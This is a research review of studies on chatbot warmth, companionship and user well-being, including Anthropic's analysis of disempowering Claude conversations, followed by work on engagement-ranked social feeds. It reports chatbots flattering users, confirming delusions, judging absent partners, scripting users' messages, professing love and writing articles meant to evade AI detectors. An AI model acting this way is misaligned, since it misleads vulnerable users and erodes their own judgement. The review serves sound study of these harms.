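Most of the headline results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model, so they exaggerate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot somewhat friendlier.

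### The appeal wore off

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions rather than tiring of the warm ones. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout.

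First-session ratings thus overstate how much people will prefer a friendly chatbot later. Developers often train models on preferences people express after one brief exchange. A developer who relied on such ratings would expect nearly three times the advantage that remained after four weeks.

But the warm versions were still ahead at the end, so a month-long test would have given the developer less reason to choose a warm version without changing the choice. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about 12 more sessions, though people's reactions may well have levelled off before then.

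### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps playing a slot machine they no longer enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which was how strongly participants agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations had finished. Separation distress was 6.04 points higher among people with a warm chatbot than among people with a cold one. It also rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer ones.

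Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week, and this decline was also faster with warmer versions. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people felt increasingly understood. Perhaps people tire of validation more slowly than of displays of affection, but the two trials also used different models and questions.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They may have become attached to it, but they were also about to lose a paid daily routine. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how attachment would develop with a product that people could keep using.

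Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sorry that a holiday is over without craving another. Return visits were no use as a measure because the researchers were paying participants to come back. Instead, at the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately for the same pay. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye there.

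This test only partly supports an effect of warmth. People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, so the warm and cold groups did not clearly differ overall. The warm group did say they were 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

The researchers also found that, in 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. The published odds ratio implies that this pattern occurred in about 25% of people with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one, or one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one.

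"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely changed could be counted as dependent. Most of the people who showed the pattern would probably also have shown it with a cold chatbot.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Of the five versions, the one at λ = 0.5 did best on engagement and produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it, so the effects did not simply increase with the dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of lived experience put people off.

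User ratings could therefore stop a company from making its chatbot absurdly affectionate, but a company that followed them would end up near the level of affection that creates the most attachment.

To see how relationship-seeking commercial models are, the team collected replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies on a 10-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of λ = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39), a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama model to the dose with the strongest effects.

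This estimate is rough. The trial included no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the real peak could be above or below 0.5. The scores also come from single replies to test prompts, which may not reflect how a product behaves over months of use.

Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no clear effect on how much they liked it or on their mental health. Warmth had a larger effect on how they thought about it. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people with a warm chatbot placed it 14 points closer to friend, though on average participants still saw theirs as more of a tool. They also became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious.

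### No lasting benefit and no clear harm

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Users of warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects within a month. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

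Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who debated policy were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something that did them more good.

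Wanting something that brings no measurable benefit, such as a soap opera, is not necessarily harmful, but it becomes a problem if it crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. The trial assigned participants only five to ten minutes of conversation a day, which is too little to displace much, and it could not measure how long they would have chosen to talk.

### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial

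In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, participants chose how much to talk to a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

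Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. Fang and colleagues reported some differences by voice and topic in March 2025, but their revised analysis supersedes those claims. The clearest remaining pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.

This pattern does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomised how people talked to the chatbot but not how much. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, but some participants go through a break-up during the month. Those people may become lonelier and also spend more evenings talking to the chatbot, so heavy users will look worse off. Accounting for how lonely everyone was at the start would not remove this problem, because the break-ups came later.

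Experiments that change how much people use AI provide stronger evidence. In one, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who gave them up for a day. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, so it also can't show that moderate use is harmless.

### Confiding in a companion

Telling another person about one's troubles is usually associated with greater closeness and well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, looked for the same pattern among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

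Only 11.8% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Both groups reported lower well-being than other users with similar intensity of use, a measure that combines time spent, number of chatbots used and attachment to them.

Among people who mainly wanted something other than companionship, such as entertainment, more intense use was associated with higher well-being, with a slope of 0.30 in the researchers' model. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, the slope was close to zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so more intense use was not clearly associated with either higher or lower well-being.

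The results for confiding are more worrying. People who were more willing to tell a chatbot personal things tended to have slightly higher well-being if they used it for purposes other than companionship (a slope of 0.08), but lower well-being if they wanted companionship (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). According to Stanford (2026), the researchers suspect one reason is that chatbots cannot share personal information in return, as a friend would.

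A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more painful things to confide. Of the most revealing conversations that users donated, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people were probably already in distress when they opened the app. The result for confiding also depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. It was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead.

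Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish which came first. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests more than these correlations support. The study still gives some reason to doubt that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but this use did not weaken the link between having few close ties and low well-being.

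### When talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports several experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot. Two longer trials did not find a benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-term university students. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games.

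| Study | Time with the chatbot | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 15 minutes | YouTube, or sitting with one's thoughts | Fell only with the chatbot |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 15 minutes | An anonymous stranger online | Fell by about the same amount |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Daily for a week | No assigned activity | Lower with the chatbot on most days |
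| UBC | Daily for two weeks | Texting a fellow student | Fell only with the student |
| UBC | Daily for two weeks | A one-sentence journal | No difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Daily for three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |

As with advice about quarrels, the result depends largely on what the chatbot is compared with. Tappin criticises some design and analysis choices in the De Freitas experiments and notes that none compared a chatbot with time spent with friends or family. The experiments are still good evidence that a chatbot gives short-term relief to someone who would otherwise sit alone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) attributes this relief to "feeling heard".

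Relief may also be easier to produce than lasting change. The students in the UBC experiment felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal, but they were no less lonely after two weeks. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that moods were better after conversations, but the questionnaires showed no improvement a month later.

The student experiment offers a clue to why a person might help more. The chatbot, called Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a human. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. There are other possible explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered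 earlier conversations. A new student might also hope to make a real friend on campus, and Sam could not become one.

The null results also have limits. With only about 90 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a modest effect. The UBC study tested first-term students, who have plenty of chances to meet people, and its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, says that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

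Chatbots built for treatment may also help more than general-purpose ones. Tappin describes a four-week trial of Therabot, which experts designed for mental health care, in people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, though waiting for treatment can itself make symptoms worse.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a longer study in which Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for companionship, and those who used them more felt more isolated four months later. Such use did not predict a significant decline in their broader sense of social connection. Because the study tracks the order of events, it is better evidence than a single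 survey, but a slow change in someone's life, such as a failing marriage, could still cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

Dunn also found a way chatbots can bring people together. In another experiment, she and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI system, while the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

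## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

In most experiments so far, researchers chose how the chatbot behaved and often what people discussed with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how people used Claude of their own accord. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Few carried a serious risk of undermining the user's judgement. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got higher ratings than average.

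### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

A chatbot might distort her beliefs by persuading her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but press her to put economic needs above the environment, which is not what she really thinks. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write her public comment. If she submits a comment that doesn't express her position, her action is at odds with her values. The definition doesn't depend on which view of the forest is right, since a chatbot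 could equally push someone who cares most about jobs into opposing the development.

A transcript rarely shows a person's deepest values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to such distortions. Doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health, but whether they cause harm depends on how they use that position. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

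### How Claude rated conversations that nobody read

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and those in which users had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations, or 7%, remained.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Finally, Opus described each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The quotations in these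 summaries illustrate what people wrote and are not verbatim.

To check Opus's ratings, a person made 350 ratings across 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have put at moderate or severe potential.

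This accuracy is good enough for a broad picture but leaves the rarest categories uncertain. Opus rated roughly 1,140 conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations that reached it, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

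### Low rates and large numbers

| Potential to distort | Severe | Moderate or severe | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 210 | Agreeing with a questionable belief |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 190 | Passing a verdict on someone's character |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 110 | Writing a complete script for the user |

Handing over decisions to Claude was the rarest problem at the severe level but the most common when moderate cases were included, so the ranking of problems depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

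About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis. This measure describes the user's circumstances, not Claude's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues put safety ahead of empowerment for someone in immediate danger. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when users were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more dependent on it.

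The rate also varied widely by subject. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, though a chart published by Anthropic shows a rate closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. The overall rates are low partly because software development came up in about 40% of conversations.

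Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of those conversations (0.076%) would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and the user would be severely vulnerable in about 300,000. Another chatbot might behave differently and attract different users, so its numbers could be much higher or lower. The calculation also counts conversations rather than people, so someone who returned to the same delusion ten times in a day would count ten times.

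### Scripts, verdicts and grand identities

In the most extreme cases of scripting, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to somebody they were attracted to. Claude supplied the wording and emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Users often sent the text unchanged and immediately asked for the next message, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The recipients may have thought they were getting to know the sender.

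Claude also passed judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave them, and in some disputes divided the blame by percentage. Where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. For example, it treated a glance or the timing of a text message as proof of love.

Opus had the same one-sided account when it rated these conversations. If a woman describes a violent husband and Claude calls his behaviour abuse, Opus cannot tell from the transcript whether Claude overreached or was right. Some of the flagged conversations may have helped people leave dangerous homes.

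Other users believed they were prophets, or that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented false information and much more often agreed with what the user already believed. Most conversations that risked distorting beliefs grew more extreme, which resembles the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Conversations about values and actions mostly stayed at the same level, with users coming back to ask Claude to judge each new decision.

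The study flagged a wide range of conversations, including a group in which users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military or political subjects, that AI detectors would miss. Opus classed these as a moderate risk to the users' own actions, although the articles' readers may have been at greater risk.

Anthropic stresses that users actively sought Claude's judgement and were not passively manipulated. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Claude answered instead of helping them work it out. The company concludes that making Claude less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough, because a chatbot can be frank about someone's marriage and still make the decision for them.

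### What users regretted

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

In another 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Typically they had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude drafted, and it had gone badly. The summary conveys their reaction as "It wasn't me." The researchers found no cases where someone had clearly adopted a value from Claude and later disowned it.

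These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets sending a break-up message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. They are also rougher than the other figures, because the team could test the relevant ratings on only a handful of real cases.

Research that starts from cases of harm has the opposite problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In every case the chatbot had professed love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Researchers can use such logs to trace in detail how a crisis developed, but not to estimate how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

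### Risky conversations got more thumbs-up

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps them longer if users give them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 of these longer-kept conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up.

The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was also higher in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that trains a model on such clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would therefore tend to reinforce some of the behaviour that put users' judgement at risk.

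Approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. This is partly true by definition, because Opus counted such a case only if the user expressed regret. Still, a company can learn from its ratings about mistakes that users recognise and come back to report, but not about false beliefs that users continue to hold.

The finding relies on ratings from a self-selected minority, who may click the buttons mainly when a conversation is unusually good or bad. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. If people who seek validation give more positive ratings in general, they might have approved of that reply just as often.

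Timing could also explain some of the difference. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Risky conversations were therefore more likely to come from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Since no month exceeded 83.7%, this could explain a gap of up to about four points above the average. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held across subjects, but they don't describe checking whether it held within each month.

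Despite these doubts, there is no sign in the ratings that users disliked the risky conversations at the time. If they had disliked them, as they dislike wrong answers, the ratings should have been below average.

### The preference model did not penalise them

Because Anthropic doesn't train Claude on raw clicks alone, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking it to confirm a conspiracy theory or make a decision for them. They then selected the 360 conversations most likely to produce such a reply.

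For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 possible replies, and Opus judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* gives the preference model more replies to choose from and so more influence on the result. The share of disempowering replies among those kept did not change substantially as *N* grew. It should have fallen if the preference model disfavoured them.

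On average, the preference model was close to neutral, whereas users' clicks favoured risky conversations. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have partly offset this tendency, but it did not make the preference model disfavour disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the model would favour such replies in ordinary training.

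Some of the replies that counted as disempowering also look harmless. In one example, it is one in the afternoon, and a user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five writes "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something quick and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation better, and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the bossier reply 0.84 and the other −0.14. Under the usual formula for preference models, that gap means raters would choose the bossier reply about 73% of the time.

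The tired user seems to lose nothing by this. Sharma and colleagues admit that Opus sometimes distinguished between replies with identical advice solely because one included a phrase like "you know best". It may be reasonable for a preference model to ignore such phrases. It is much more concerning if the model scores replies the same whether or not they confirm a paranoid belief, and an average over all 360 prompts does not separate the two cases.

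### Perhaps people want someone else to decide

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People regularly leave decisions to doctors, mechanics and spouses, often rightly. By the study's definition, deferring is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the person's own, or actions that don't fit their values. Someone who lets Claude choose their lunch so that they can concentrate on a report is arguably acting on their priorities.

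This argument is weaker for a message ending a relationship, because the recipient expects to hear what the sender thinks. The best test would be whether people still endorse deferring to Claude once they know the consequences. Some users in the transcripts did not, but people who were glad they followed Claude's advice had no further reason to come back and mention it, so the study can't show which group is larger.

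### Why the rate rose during 2025

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before then, but there are two reasons to doubt that the new models alone caused the increase. It built up over several months, whereas a change caused only by new models should have been more sudden. Anthropic also says that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of Claude to the next.

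Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different kind of user may have started rating conversations. Better models could also raise the rate by making fewer mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 300 are complaints about broken code, a better model that eliminates 200 of the complaints raises the risky share from 2% to 2.5%, even though there are still only 20 risky conversations. A shift towards personal subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the subjects with the highest risk.

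Sharma and colleagues found that in months when mental health was a more popular subject, conversations about it also had more disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weak evidence that users sought out riskier conversations, because both figures rose over the same 14 months and almost any two rising trends correlate strongly.

### Following up with the users

Single transcripts leave out what people did next and whom else they consulted. In its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that 22% of users mentioned that they had also sought support from friends, family, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it.

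Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) surveyed about 2,000 Claude users and compared their answers with their usage. How people approached AI was more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. According to Yuan's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the full report, people who said they used AI deliberately and felt in control of it did better on all four measures of well-being, while time spent and number of conversations showed no clear relationship with well-being. If so, companies may learn little about how their users are doing from the usage figures that are easiest to collect.

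Anthropic surveyed 624 of these people again after six months. Their ratings of their relationships had not changed significantly, but their sense of being capable fell from 4.21 to 4.12, and the drop was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds. Without a comparison group, Anthropic can't tell whether Claude caused the decline. Fewer than a third of the original participants took part in both surveys, and those who did may not be typical.

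OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users' feelings about the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of acute distress alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The technology newsletter Platformer reported that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. These weekly shares of users can't be compared directly with Claude's rates per conversation, and they concern crises rather than gradual loss of judgement.

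OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise that some risks appear only across many messages. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise these risks, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so other developers can apply them to their own chatbots. Outside researchers still depend on the companies for access to conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results.

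## Social media feeds: what ranking by engagement does to public argument

Chatbots have had a mass audience only since the end of 2022, which limits what we can know about their slow effects. Social media feeds have a longer record. Twitter, now called X, began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, and researchers have since compared what people see, feel and think with and without it. They largely agree that ranking by engagement shows people more anger and partisan hostility, but disagree about whether this makes people dislike their political opponents more in the long run. They have hardly measured whether it makes people worse at arguing.

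### How an angry post wins

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the system ranked the "For You" feed. Each time someone opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the person followed. It then scored each post in the usual way, by adding up the weighted probabilities of a like, a repost, a reply and other reactions.

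Suppose one post explains how a new housing law works, and another calls everyone who voted for it a traitor. The weights below are Twitter's from 2023, and the probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Informative post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| Repost | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.158** | **0.295** |

The angry post attracts far fewer likes and reposts but scores nearly twice as high, because people are four times as likely to reply to it. X published new weights in August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5. If the other weights stayed the same, the angry post would still score slightly higher, at 0.125 compared with 0.115.

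According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the formula also gave a high weight to the chance that a user would complain by clicking something like "not interested in this tweet". But that helps only if people use the button, and someone busy answering an infuriating post may not.

Researchers disagree about whether replies are a good sign. Li and Gao treat them as thoughtful because writing a reply takes more effort than clicking "like". When total engagement was the same, replies made up 33% of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility sources. Li and Gao attribute the advantage of low-credibility posts to adding weighted reactions into one score, which lets many likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. In their simulation of X's ranking, using posts about the 2024 election,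 changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts with too few predicted replies and quotations reduced it much more.

A study published in *PNAS* in August 2026 points the other way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values and recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies were only 6.8% of people's reactions, but they were where the researchers found people engaging with views they opposed. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the algorithm's reply predictor had been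 the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said that X had since boosted it 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Both findings can be right, since a reply may be a considered answer or an insult and the formula gives each the same weight. X therefore can't solve the problem just by adjusting the weight on replies, because a low weight favours posts that people share without thinking and a high one favours posts that start fights.

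### What ranking by engagement amplifies

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared the posts in people's ranked Twitter feeds with those they would have seen without ranking. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all these posts one at a time, in random order.

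The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (0.24). Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about their opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

People had chosen to follow the accounts behind the chronological posts, so those choices can't fully explain the difference. To check whether people wanted the angrier posts, the team asked whether they would like to see more posts like each one. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones (−0.18). In Twitter's A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for politics the company's measure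 conflicted with what users said they wanted.

Participants felt more of every emotion the team measured when they read the ranked feed, including anger (0.27) and happiness (0.12). This surprised the researchers, who had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry because Twitter presumably kept whatever brought users back.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the posts that each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the team broke ties between equally valued posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without people seeing more of their own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from,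 but a platform with millions could look for civil posts by opponents, which readers might welcome.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests finer controls that let people choose how much weight their feed gives to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein warns that such feeds could themselves become echo chambers.

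William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues controlled the ranking themselves, which auditors of X can't do, by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

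*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* shows that the measured effect of engagement ranking depends heavily on which content is counted. After the election, engagement ranking increased moral outrage by up to 79% compared with the chronological feed. It increased a broader category, which also included other moral, emotional and group-related content, by 23% after the election and 5% before it.

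Ranking changes whose posts people see, as well as the tone. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds in 2023. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose even more.

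### Does a calmer feed make people less hostile?

Affective polarisation is the tendency to dislike the opposing party and its supporters while feeling warmly towards one's own. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether changing a feed would change these ratings. *Science* published the study in 2025.

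In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About one post in ten did, even after they excluded people who saw little politics. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added them to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

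People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw 23% more ended it 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Most participants noticed no change in their experience, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. While people were scrolling, anger and sadness also fell with fewer hostile posts and rose with more, but the survey afterwards did not show these changes.

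This experiment shows that hostile posts affect readers, but not how much of the hostility in their feeds comes from X's ranking formula. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more reactions than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility mostly because it promotes political posts in general, some of which are hostile.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a longer and larger trial. They invited researchers to propose better ranking systems, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five systems, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. One system promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second did the same and also demoted insults and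 outrage. A third recommended posts that defied party stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

On average, the new systems reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a new system would be less polarised than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues say this reverses two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. This comparison makes a small change sound large, but a platform could apply the change to all its users and keep it running.

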